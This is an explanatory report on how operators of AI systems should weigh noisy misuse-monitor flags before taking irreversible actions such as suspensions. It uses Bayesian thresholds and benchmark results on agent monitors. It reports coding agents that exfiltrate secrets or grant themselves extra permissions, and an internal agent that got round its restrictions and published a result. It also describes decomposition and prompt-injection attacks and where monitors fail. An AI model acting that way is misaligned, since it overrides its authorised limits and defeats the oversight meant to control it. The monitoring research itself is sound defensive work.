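# When to take irreversible action on noisy signs of AI misuse

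## What choice does an operator face when a misuse signal arrives?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public watch for people who use them to do harm. These systems include chat assistants and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes misuse as a user deliberately telling the system to do something harmful that its developer did not intend. Its example is a hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure.

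The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system, has to find misuse among a much larger amount of ordinary use and decide how to respond. It rarely knows for certain that it has found a real case. Some responses do little harm when they are wrong, because the user can simply ask again. Others destroy work or lock people out of their accounts. Waiting for more certainty can also do harm, because nobody can take back data that an attacker has already copied.

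### Signals and their errors

A misuse monitor is a classifier, a model or a person that scores requests, sessions or agent actions for signs of misuse. A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent on a task. The monitor's score or flag is the signal, and it may be wrong. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the monitor reads the messages that pass between user, agent and tools, gives each one it examines a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and raises a flag the first time the score reaches a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people.

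A flag on legitimate use is a false alarm, and misuse that raises no flag is a miss. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), which covers the older field of intrusion detection in computer networks, defines the false-alarm rate as the probability of an alert given that there is no intrusion, and the miss rate as the probability of no alert given that there is one. Both rates are conditional on whether there is an intrusion. An operator who receives a flag doesn't know whether there is misuse and has to infer it from the flag.

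Getting from one to the other requires three more quantities. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are misuse, regardless of any signal. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a signal is under misuse than under legitimate use. Combining the two gives the posterior probability, which is the probability of misuse given the signals so far.

A misuse flag can be correct even when the account holder is not to blame. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides an instruction in an email or a web page, and the agent reads it and obeys. Pramod and colleagues count this as misuse, but the account holder has done nothing wrong, so suspending the account would punish the victim.

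### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is misuse. Its monitor flags 90% of misuse sessions and 1% of legitimate ones. These round figures are illustrative.

| | Misuse | Legitimate use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

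P(misuse | flag) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.00009 / 0.010089 ≈ 0.0089

So a flagged session has a 0.89% chance of being misuse. Odds give the same answer faster. Before the flag, the odds of misuse are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, gives 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. The flag makes misuse about 89 times more probable, but misuse is so rare that more than 99 flags in 100 still fall on legitimate users.

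Ignoring the starting figure is the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that useful intrusion detection needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, and complains that the field still has no clear idea of what "low" means. In our example, a monitor that caught all 100 misusers with the same false-alarm rate would raise the posterior only to 0.99%. For a flag to be as likely right as wrong, a monitor that catches 90% of misusers would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one legitimate session in 11,000, which is 111 times lower than its current rate.

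The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which is probably the number the operator knows least about, because it can count only the misuse it finds. If 1 session in 1,000 were misuse, the same flag would indicate an 8.3% probability of misuse, compared with 98.9% on a test set that was half misuse. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark built to study it, so they avoid F1, a popular accuracy score that shifts with the share of harmful cases. They instead report the share of misuse caught while the false-alarm rate stays under 10%. Even a 10% rate would be far too high here, because the service would raise 99,990 false alarms.

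### Responses from mildest to most severe

Shah and colleagues divide responses into soft and hard interventions. In a soft intervention, the operator changes what the model produces by inserting an extra instruction or having a language model rewrite the answer without its harmful content. In a hard intervention, the operator blocks the output or replaces it with a canned reply. Hard interventions are more forceful, but not necessarily more permanent. A user whose answer is blocked can rephrase and try again within seconds, while someone who gets a quietly weakened answer may rely on it and never find out.

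The table below lists the wider range of responses. The order is rough because the same response can be trivial for one user and serious for another.

| Response | What a legitimate user loses if it was a mistake | What the operator can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or a rewritten answer | Some usefulness, perhaps without knowing it | A full answer, if the user notices and asks again |
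| Refusal | One answer and a little time | Nearly everything |
| Identity check | Time and privacy; access, for those without documents | Access, but not the privacy |
| Pause | Time, and possibly a deadline | The work, from the point where it stopped |
| Ended session | The thread of a conversation, or an agent's unfinished work | A fresh session and any saved files |
| Suspended account | Everything the user does through the account | The account, but not the days without it |
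| Disabled agent | All its tasks in progress and whatever depends on them | Its permissions, but not unsaved work |
| Withdrawn model | The service, including for users who raised no flag | The model, unless the operator has destroyed it |

At the mild end, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the model from responding at all. Shah and colleagues suggest that inserting text that nudges a model to refuse may bother innocent users less than ending the chat. They also mention switching a suspect to a weaker model, which lets the developer keep gathering data about malicious use, assuming that the weaker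 model cannot do large-scale harm and that the misuser does not react to the change.

An identity check requires users to prove who they are before continuing. Banks do this routinely, and Shah and colleagues propose similar vetting for people who want access to dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a short blog post, reports that from July 8, 2026, Anthropic would request photo ID and selfies from personal account holders when it suspected abuse or underage use.

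A pause is a temporary halt that keeps the session's or agent's state so that work can resume. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one for agents that run for hours or days. A monitor reviews the agent's full sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI built this for its own staff, to catch a model overstepping its instructions. When the concern is misuse, someone other than the user has to decide whether the alarm was false, because the user is the suspect.

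The harm from ending an innocent person's session depends on what was in it. According to a news report that techyes reposted, a user whose chat Claude has ended cannot send new messages in it, but can start another chat or edit and retry earlier messages. That person loses very little. Someone whose agent is stopped six hours into a job, with half its changes made and no saved record of the rest, can lose much more.

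Anthropic (2026), in its Transparency Hub, reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026, which works out to about 11% of appeals succeeding. For the previous half-year it reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about 3%. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, because people with a good case may never appeal and the bans also cover breaches of other rules, such as those on supported regions. Still, the company reversed 42,000 of its own bans in six months, and those users had lost access to their accounts until the reversal.

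Operators can often respond more narrowly than by disabling an agent or withdrawing a model. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it prepared the option of switching the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list many such partial measures, including caps on the number of prompts and limits on an agent's autonomy. The most drastic measures on their list are full market removal and decommissioning, which can include destroying the model. They warn that shutting down a model can break applications that other firms have built on it, and in some industries could lead to deaths, so they recommend that operators prepare fallback systems beforehand.

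A withdrawal can be temporary. In June 2026, Anthropic halted access to its most advanced models after the US government declared them a security risk and barred all non-US users, as Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported. TheStreet (2026) later called the episode a 19-day ban. A government order rather than a monitor's flag triggered the halt, but customers who depended on the models still lost that time.

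### Four kinds of irreversibility

An intervention is irreversible if nobody can undo its main harms when it turns out to be a mistake. Those harms take several forms, and an intervention that avoids one can cause another.

The most visible effect of stopping an agent is lost work or state. An agent's state includes its files, its running programs and its record of what it has done. If the operator saves these first, the main loss is time.

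Shutting a system down can also destroy evidence. According to Portland State University's *Incident Response*, a course page on computer security, the most common mistake in the field is destroying evidence in the rush to stop the damage. Switching off a machine wipes its working memory, which holds encryption keys and traces of running programs. The recommended order is to isolate the machine, copy the memory, and only then remove the intruder. A company that hosts a chat assistant normally has the transcript already, so ending a chat destroys little evidence. An agent's computing environment is more like the machine in the course page, so shutting it down could destroy more. In both cases, the operator also loses the chance to learn from what the user would have done next.

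A third loss is secrecy, because the misuser learns that someone has noticed him. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020), joint guidance from the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, warns that hasty action can lead an intruder to hide his tracks or do something worse, such as set off ransomware. It advises collecting evidence first, and quietly reducing an account's privileges when the intruder must not find out. The US cybersecurity agency's summary of the advice (CISA, 2020) adds that defenders who block an adversary's infrastructure too early can lose sight of what he is doing.

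How well this carries over to AI services is uncertain. A suspended user loses that account, whereas a network intruder probably has several stolen passwords. But the suspended user may open a new account or split the request into harmless-looking pieces. Secrecy also hurts legitimate users, who can't object to a mistake they don't know about. After a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Misusers would get the same notice.

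Finally, an intervention can leave the operator less able to intervene again. It may use up one of a fixed number of attempts, hours of a reviewer's time, or some of customers' and managers' tolerance for interruptions. O'Brien and colleagues observe that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to pull models once they are built into many other products.

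### Two errors and the remaining interventions

The operator can err by acting against a legitimate user or by failing to act in time against a misuser. The second error covers more than the monitor's 10 misses, because it includes every true flag that the operator sets aside or reaches too late. Pramod and colleagues describe an example in which an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects passwords from the replies, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would disrupt work in which nothing harmful has happened yet, while a flag at message 71 would come after the harm is complete. In a similar case at OpenAI, an internal agent that no user had misused got round its restrictions and published a result on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method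 and went on to use it.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that operators set tolerances for both false positives and false negatives, and record how many of each occur. Operators can count false positives by reviewing flags, but a false negative raises no flag, so they may learn of it only from a victim or an outside researcher.

The operator can weigh the two errors against each other to set an action threshold, the posterior probability above which an intervention is expected to do less harm than its alternative. Setting the threshold one flag at a time ignores the remaining interventions, which is how many more the operator can make before it runs into a limit on their number, its staff's time or its authority. Suppose the operator in the example suspends accounts in the order their flags arrive, and can suspend only as many as its staff can review on appeal.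 It will suspend about 111 legitimate users for each misuser, and may have no suspensions left when a much stronger signal arrives later in the day.

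## How reliable are current misuse monitors?

In the running example, the monitor flags 90% of misuse and 1% of legitimate use. Researchers who tested monitors in 2025 and 2026 found that many catch about 90% of misuse but usually flag far more than 1% of legitimate use. AI companies report that their deployed classifiers flag well under 1% of live traffic, but those figures don't measure how much misuse the classifiers miss.

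### The unified benchmark

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. It covers decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, and prompt injection. The users' requests and the opening parts of the injection transcripts come from older datasets. A single language model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote the rest, including the simulated tool output.

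The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups. Fourteen use general language models instructed to look for misuse, and three use guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The set-ups differ in what the monitor reads, what it judges and how often it scores. The simplest reads only the agent's latest message. Others read the whole conversation so far and score either every message or only the agent's. In a two-step design called extract-and-evaluate, a model picks out at least five suspicious or reassuring quotes, and a second model call scores them without the rest of the transcript.

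Only the first flag in a transcript counts. It is well timed if it falls between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal. The median length of that window is ten messages in decomposition attacks and only two in injection attacks.

The 10% false-alarm budget limits how low the threshold can go, and a single flag anywhere in a benign transcript uses up part of it. Within that limit, the researchers looked for the threshold that caught the most attacks and, separately, the one that gave the most well-timed flags. These are the results for five set-ups running on Gemma 4:

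| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition attacks caught (well timed) | Injection attacks caught (well timed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78% (33%) | 82% (62%) |
| Whole conversation | The intent behind the tasks | 96% (17%) | No threshold within budget |
| Whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94% (43%) | 99.7% (95%) |
| Extracted quotes | How suspicious the agent is | 93% (50%) | 99.5% (90%) |
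| User and tool messages only | Probability of a harmful goal | 94% (14%) | No threshold within budget |

The monitor that judges intent caught almost every decomposition attack, but on injection attacks it ranked a harmful transcript above a benign one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The benign injection transcripts also contain the attacker's instruction, but the agent ignores it, so only the agent's behaviour distinguishes them from the harmful ones. Guard models had a milder version of the same problem. Llama Guard 4 caught 83% to 89% of decomposition attacks, depending on the policy it was given, but only about half of injection attacks. Qwen3Guard caught 69% of decomposition attacks and 24% of injection attacks.

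Most of the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers inspected 21 of them and judged that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, two fell on steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake. An operator who acted on the 18 would have stopped a real attack before it did any damage, but with less evidence to justify a severe response.

The timing results also depend on a favourable choice of threshold. The researchers chose thresholds using the same benign transcripts on which they measured false alarms, whereas an operator has to choose in advance. When they set the threshold on a separate tenth of the benign transcripts, the monitor that reads everything and judges actions made well-timed flags in 21% of decomposition attacks, down from 43%, and its false-alarm rate was 13%. It still caught 96% of the attacks at some point, so the change affected detection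 much less than timing.

The benchmark also includes copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Most monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, almost always on a message before the refusal, while the one that judges intent flagged 82% to 99% with nearly every model. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent does no harm. Whether an operator should count them the same way depends on the response it is considering. Stopping the session achieves little once the agent has refused, but the user's harmful request is still relevant to a decision about suspension.

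### StepShield and early detection

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that go rogue, departing from their authorised task in ways that cause or risk harm. Monitoring for this is similar to monitoring for misuse, though the user may have done nothing wrong. The dataset has 9,429 trajectories, or step-by-step records of an agent's work, which language models wrote from 127 incident patterns. The team drew these patterns from its own experience with deployed agents and from public databases of attacks and AI failures. In each rogue trajectory, the agent works normally up to a labelled step, then does something like sending out secrets or giving itself extra permissions. The main results come from 216 trajectories, half rogue and half clean, based on patterns the team had not used in development.

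The researchers measured timing in several ways:

- The Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected rogue trajectories in which the first flag comes at the first bad step or up to three steps later.
- The Intervention Gap is the average number of steps from the first bad step to the first flag. It is negative when flags tend to come before the bad step.
- Tokens Saved is the share of the agent's text, counted from the first bad step, whose effects a stop at the flag would prevent.

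The Early Intervention Rate leaves out missed attacks, so multiplying it by the detection rate gives the share of all rogue trajectories that a monitor catches in time. Tokens Saved leaves out every flag that comes before the bad step, which makes monitors that usually flag too soon look better than they are.

A monitor that searches for 847 suspicious text patterns caught 86% of rogue trajectories. But its Early Intervention Rate, the share of caught trajectories that it flagged in time, was only 23%, compared with 24% for flagging a random step. Its average gap was minus 5 steps. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model acting as a judge, caught 95% of rogue trajectories, with an Early Intervention Rate of 89% and an average gap of minus 0.4 steps. Overall, the judge caught about 85% of all rogue trajectories in time, and the pattern matcher caught about 20%.

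The team built the data so that the agent does only its assigned job until the first bad step. A flag before that step must therefore be a false match on something ordinary, such as a command that also appears in honest code. The pattern matcher also flagged 78% of the clean trajectories, which supports this explanation. Its likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.1, and most of its apparent success is coincidence. The same reasoning would wrongly dismiss some early flags in decomposition attacks, where the user has a harmful goal from the beginning.

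The false-alarm figures are less reliable than the timing results. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.6% of clean trajectories in the main test, but 36.4% in a larger set based on the patterns used in development, where it also caught only 62% of rogue trajectories. The pattern matcher's false-alarm rate fell from 78% to 19%, so it raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1-mini on the larger set. Felicia and colleagues think the larger set's clean examples are unusually hard for the judge and easy for the pattern matcher. They may be right, but an operator can't be sure its own users resemble the set on which its monitor did better.

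### What companies report about deployed classifiers

The published figures for live systems are self-reported. Anthropic's best-documented classifiers look for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage version. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then decides whether to refuse based on a weighted combination of the two scores. Anthropic ran it in a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the results, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

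That figure counts both correct and mistaken flags, so at most about 1 legitimate query in 2,000 is flagged by mistake. The operator can't tell from it how likely a flag is to be correct, because that also depends on how common misuse is. A million queries would produce 500 flags. If 100 of those queries were misuse and the system caught them all, one flag in five would be correct. If only one query were misuse, at least 499 of the 500 flags would be false. The rate is also per query, so a long session is more likely to be flagged by mistake than a single query.

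Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the system in Anthropic's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). But the 0.38% is the increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations, and one conversation can contain many queries. When they rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so false alarms probably fell by much less than the comparison with 0.38% suggests.

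Anthropic can't measure its live detection rate without knowing how much misuse there is, so it relies on simulated attacks. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. In a separate trial on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the best probe on its own let about 1.4% succeed while refusing 0.1% of ordinary chats. Those are good results, but they cover only one narrow subject and attacks that testers thought of.

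Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in Gemini. Their headline measure combines the rates of false alarms and misses on test sets, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. This is useful for choosing between designs, but calculating a likelihood ratio requires the separate rates. In the best design, the probe decided clear cases and passed about 8% of cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide.

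### Why test figures mislead in deployment

Misuse is common in all of these tests. About two thirds of the transcripts in the pooled decomposition test are harmful, as are half of those in StepShield's main test. Felicia and colleagues adjust for this and calculate that 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's alerts would be correct if 8.1% of trajectories were rogue. They call 8.1% a realistic rate, but it is 810 times the running example's rate of 1 in 10,000. The next table applies the example's rate to several of the monitors.

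| Monitor and test | Misuse flagged | Legitimate use flagged | Likelihood ratio | Posterior after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.89% |
| Pramod and colleagues: whole conversation, judging actions, decomposition | 94% | Up to 10% | About 9.4 | 0.09% |
| Pramod and colleagues: Llama Guard 4, benchmark's policy, injection | 52% | Up to 10% | About 5.2 | 0.05% |
| Felicia and colleagues: text patterns, main test | 86% | 78% | 1.1 | 0.01% |
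| Felicia and colleagues: GPT-4.1-mini, main test | 95% | 5.6% | 17 | 0.17% |
| Felicia and colleagues: GPT-4.1-mini, larger set | 62% | 36.4% | 1.7 | 0.02% |
| Felicia and colleagues: o4-mini, main test | 88% | 0.9% | 95 | 0.94% |

Only o4-mini, another OpenAI model, matches the example's monitor, and its false-alarm rate was estimated from one false alarm in 108 clean trajectories. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.02% to 5%. To be 95% sure that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 legitimate sessions with no false alarms. Showing that it is below 0.009%, the level at which a flag in the example would be as likely right as wrong, would take about 33,000 such sessions. People who deliberately try to evade a monitor will probably also succeed more often than its test results suggest.

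### Scores that are not probabilities

A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the sessions it scores at 0.9 are misuse. Pramod and colleagues asked several monitors for the probability that a conversation was malicious, and one gave its highest score to 31% of the benign transcripts in the decomposition test. An operator can't fix this by raising the threshold, because no higher score is available. With a false-positive budget of 2% instead of 10%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave a single whole-number score each time, had a similar problem. On decomposition attacks, a threshold of 9 out of 10 flagged about 14% of benign transcripts, while a threshold of 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of attacks.

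Even a calibrated score can be wrong after deployment. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half misuse. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1, and since the starting odds were even, the likelihood ratio is 9. At the example's base rate, the same score means a 0.09% chance of misuse. The operator should treat the score as a signal and estimate its likelihood ratio, preferably from its own traffic.

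Thresholds also don't transfer reliably from one setting to another. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of chats in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. The systems guarded different models, which may explain some of the difference.

A monitor's scores sometimes become meaningless. One of the models that Pramod and colleagues tested used up its output allowance on reasoning before it gave a score, so their software recorded the minimum score. Its ability to tell harmful from benign transcripts fell from nearly perfect to chance. An operator could mistake these low scores for an absence of misuse. The researchers suggest tracking how many different score values a monitor produces, because a sudden drop in that number reveals the failure even when nobody knows which sessions are harmful.

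### Legitimate work that resembles misuse

Kramár and colleagues studied cyber misuse partly because it is hard to distinguish from useful work. People defending a network ask many of the same questions as people attacking one, and both can resemble ordinary programmers. Biology has a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, even though all the classifiers were set to refuse the same share of ordinary chats.

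A classifier's average false-alarm rate can be much lower than its rate for some professions. If 1% of queries came from scientists in sensitive fields and all the false alarms fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of their queries. The choice of test population also matters a great deal. *Constitutional Classifiers* set thresholds that allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn chats, but by up to 5 points on a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful.

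Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did worse on long ones, and that one common design raised too many false alarms on them. Training on long prompts helps but costs more than ten times as much. Poor performance on long inputs is a particular concern for agents, whose sessions can run for hours.

### When two monitors make the same mistake

A second monitor is most useful if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the running example, one flag gives a 0.89% chance of misuse. If a second monitor with the same error rates and independent errors also flags the session, the chance rises to 45%. If the second monitor always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 0.89%. An intermediate case is more realistic. For example, if the second monitor flags 95% of the misuse and half of the false alarms among sessions the first has flagged, its flag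 has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 and raises the chance of misuse to about 1.7%.

Monitors that rely on the same kind of evidence are likely to share mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of three classifiers on recorded attacks. Two were external classifiers that read the text of the exchange, and the third was a probe that read the model's internal activations. The two text classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the larger text classifier. Pairing the probe with that larger classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two text classifiers, and it used less compute.

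Reliability also depends on how an operator combines monitors. In StepShield, a hybrid system let the pattern matcher decide whenever it was confident and used a language model only for uncertain cases. It raised false alarms on 44% of clean trajectories because the language model never checked the pattern matcher's confident mistakes. By contrast, Anthropic's first stage can only send an exchange for closer review, so it can flag far more traffic without refusing it.

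Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe and the text classifier on attacks, so their result is evidence that the two monitors miss different attacks. An operator deciding whether two flags justify a suspension also needs to know whether the monitors raise false alarms on different people. It could find out by running the second monitor on sessions that the first had flagged and human reviewers had cleared.

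## How sure should an operator be before acting on a signal?

After one flag, a session in the running example has a 0.89% chance of being misuse. That is far too low to justify closing someone's account, but it might justify asking them a question. How sure the operator needs to be depends on how much harm a mistaken intervention would do and how much a justified one would prevent.

### Deriving the action threshold

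Write p for the posterior probability of misuse. Suppose that ending a legitimate session costs C, and that ending a misuse session prevents harm L. If the operator ends the session, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × C. If it leaves the session running, the expected harm is p × L. Ending the session is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

Let C be 100 and L be 1,000 in the running example. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters. The action threshold is then 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%. After one flag, ending the session would prevent about 9 units of harm on average and cause about 99, so the operator should let it continue. After a second, independent flag, the posterior is 44.8%, and ending the session would prevent about 448 units and cause about 55.

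The second session is still probably legitimate. A threshold of 9.1% means the operator will tolerate up to ten mistakes for each misuser it stops. An operator that finds this unacceptable thinks the harm of a mistake is more than a tenth of L, and should raise C.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extends it to doctors who can also order a test. The paper derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first in between.

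Elkan's machine learning paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) warns that people sometimes choose error costs that make no economic sense. An operator can avoid this by defining both C and L as comparisons between acting and not acting. C is how much worse off people are if the operator ends a legitimate session than if it doesn't, and L is how much better off they are if it ends a misuse session.

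Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that base rates and costs affect the best decision only through a single ratio, which is the base rate of misuse times the cost of missing it, divided by the base rate of legitimate use times the cost of wrongly acting against it. Here the ratio is (0.0001 × 1,000) / (0.9999 × 100), or about 1 to 1,000. The operator therefore needs evidence that is at least 1,000 times as probable under misuse as under legitimate use, but one flag has a likelihood ratio of only 90. Underestimating the base rate by a factor of ten distorts the decision exactly as much as underestimating L by a factor of ten.

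The threshold is much lower for a response that does little harm if the signal is wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) analyzes a customer-service system in which an error that reaches the customer costs $50, while having a senior employee review a correct draft costs $0.42. The threshold for a review is therefore 0.83%, slightly below the 0.89% probability that one flag gives in our example. With C and L as above, one flag would justify any response that prevents the full harm and does less than 9 units of harm to a legitimate user. A short pause might meet both conditions.

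### Overlapping flags and interventions that fail

The 44.8% figure assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. For the partly overlapping monitors in the previous section, the posterior is only about 1.7%, so the operator should not end the session. The posterior reaches 9.1% if the second flag has a likelihood ratio of about 11 among sessions the first monitor has already flagged. A second monitor that catches 90% of the misuse in those sessions can therefore repeat up to 8% of the first monitor's false alarms and still bring the posterior to that level.

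Ending a session may also fail to prevent the harm, because the misuser may open another one or already have what they wanted. If ending it prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the threshold becomes C / (C + eL). The threshold is 16.7% when e is one half and 50% when e is one tenth. Two independent flags give a posterior of 44.8%, so ending the session on that evidence is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 12% of the harm.

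Over the million sessions in the example, the average results are:

| Rule for ending a session | Misuse sessions ended | Legitimate sessions ended | Harm prevented | Cost of mistakes | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 90 | 9,999 | 90,000 | 999,900 | −909,900 |
| Two independent flags | 81 | 100 | 81,000 | 10,000 | +71,000 |
| Two overlapping flags | 85.5 | 4,999.5 | 85,500 | 499,950 | −414,450 |
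| Two independent flags, preventing a tenth of the harm | 81 | 100 | 8,100 | 10,000 | −1,900 |

All the misuse in the example would cause 100,000 units of harm if the operator did nothing. Ending every flagged session would cause about ten times that much harm.

### The misuse-use tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe the same problem for whole policies, such as filtering a model's outputs or restricting who can use it. They observe that nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses also hinders good ones, and call this the misuse-use tradeoff. They assess it by multiplying two ratios.

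The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. It equals the number of misuses divided by the number of uses, times the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a use. The targetedness ratio measures how well the intervention separates the two. It equals the share of misuses that the intervention catches divided by the share of uses it catches by mistake, times its average effect on the misuses divided by its average effect on the uses. (In words, Anderljung and Hazell define this second ratio the other way up, but their formula has misuse on top, which fits the rest of their argument.)

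If the product is above 1, the intervention prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose an average legitimate session in the example is worth 200 and ending it destroys half of that, which gives the same C of 100. The value ratio is 1/9,999 × 1,000/200, or 0.0005. If ending a misuse session prevents all the harm, the targetedness ratio for one flag is 90 × 2 = 180, and the product is 0.09. For two independent flags, the product is 8.1. Requiring a product above 1 is the same as the action threshold written in odds, so the two methods always agree.

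Anderljung and Hazell help show why both C and L should include effects on people other than the user. If academics lose access to a model, for instance, society becomes less able to scrutinise it, and that loss belongs in C. L should include wider harms such as the one spam filters prevent, since email would be less useful to everyone without them. An operator will set C too low if it counts only the inconvenience to the suspended customer, and L too low if it counts only the direct victim's losses.

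The paper also gives an example of a poorly targeted tool, a classifier that OpenAI built to recognise AI-written text. The classifier caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, for a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. According to the paper, that may not be good enough to act on.

### When an accurate alarm makes things worse

Even when a signal makes misuse very likely, the available intervention may not help. The best experiments on this question involve agents and robots failing at their tasks, rather than misuse. In those settings, researchers can run the same attempt with and without the intervention.

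In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent was going to fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it scored a failing run higher than a successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. One agent, MiniMax-M2.1, succeeded on 64% of a question-answering test without these interventions, but even the best result with them was 38.5%. The agent often went wrong after a correction it hadn't needed.

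Intervening in an AI agent's run can rescue a run that would have failed or ruin one that would have succeeded. Intervention helps on average if the failure rate without it is above the ruin rate divided by the sum of the ruin and rescue rates. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household, the interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so the failure rate had to be above 82% for intervention to help. The actual rate was 89%, and the best intervention with clear statistical support raised success by 2.8 percentage points in the full test.

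Milder responses can work even when a much larger share of alarms are false. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) describes inserting a low-confidence tag into a model's reasoning when a monitor suspects an error. In the most favourable cases, this would improve accuracy even if more than 70% of the monitor's flags were wrong.

In *RESCUE* (October 2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues applied a similar test to robot policies, the models that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. They ran 1,562 attempts at simulated tasks, saving the state of the simulator and policy along the way, then ran 128,340 continuations from the saved points with different responses. They also calculated when it is worth stopping an attempt and resetting the robot. Stopping early saves time if the attempt would have failed, but otherwise wastes a reset and another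 attempt.

The break-even false-alarm rate is the share of successful attempts that a monitor can interrupt before the wasted resets take more time than the monitor saves. The table shows results for a monitor that sounds an alarm when the arm stops making progress. The last two rows give a posterior and an action threshold calculated from the study's figures.

| | OpenVLA-OFT policy | π0.5 policy |
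|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures that trigger an alarm | 88% | 52% |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Break-even rate for a perfect, instant detector | 2.78–3.32% | 2.02–2.39% |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 66% | 49% |
| Chance needed to justify a reset | 93% | 94% |

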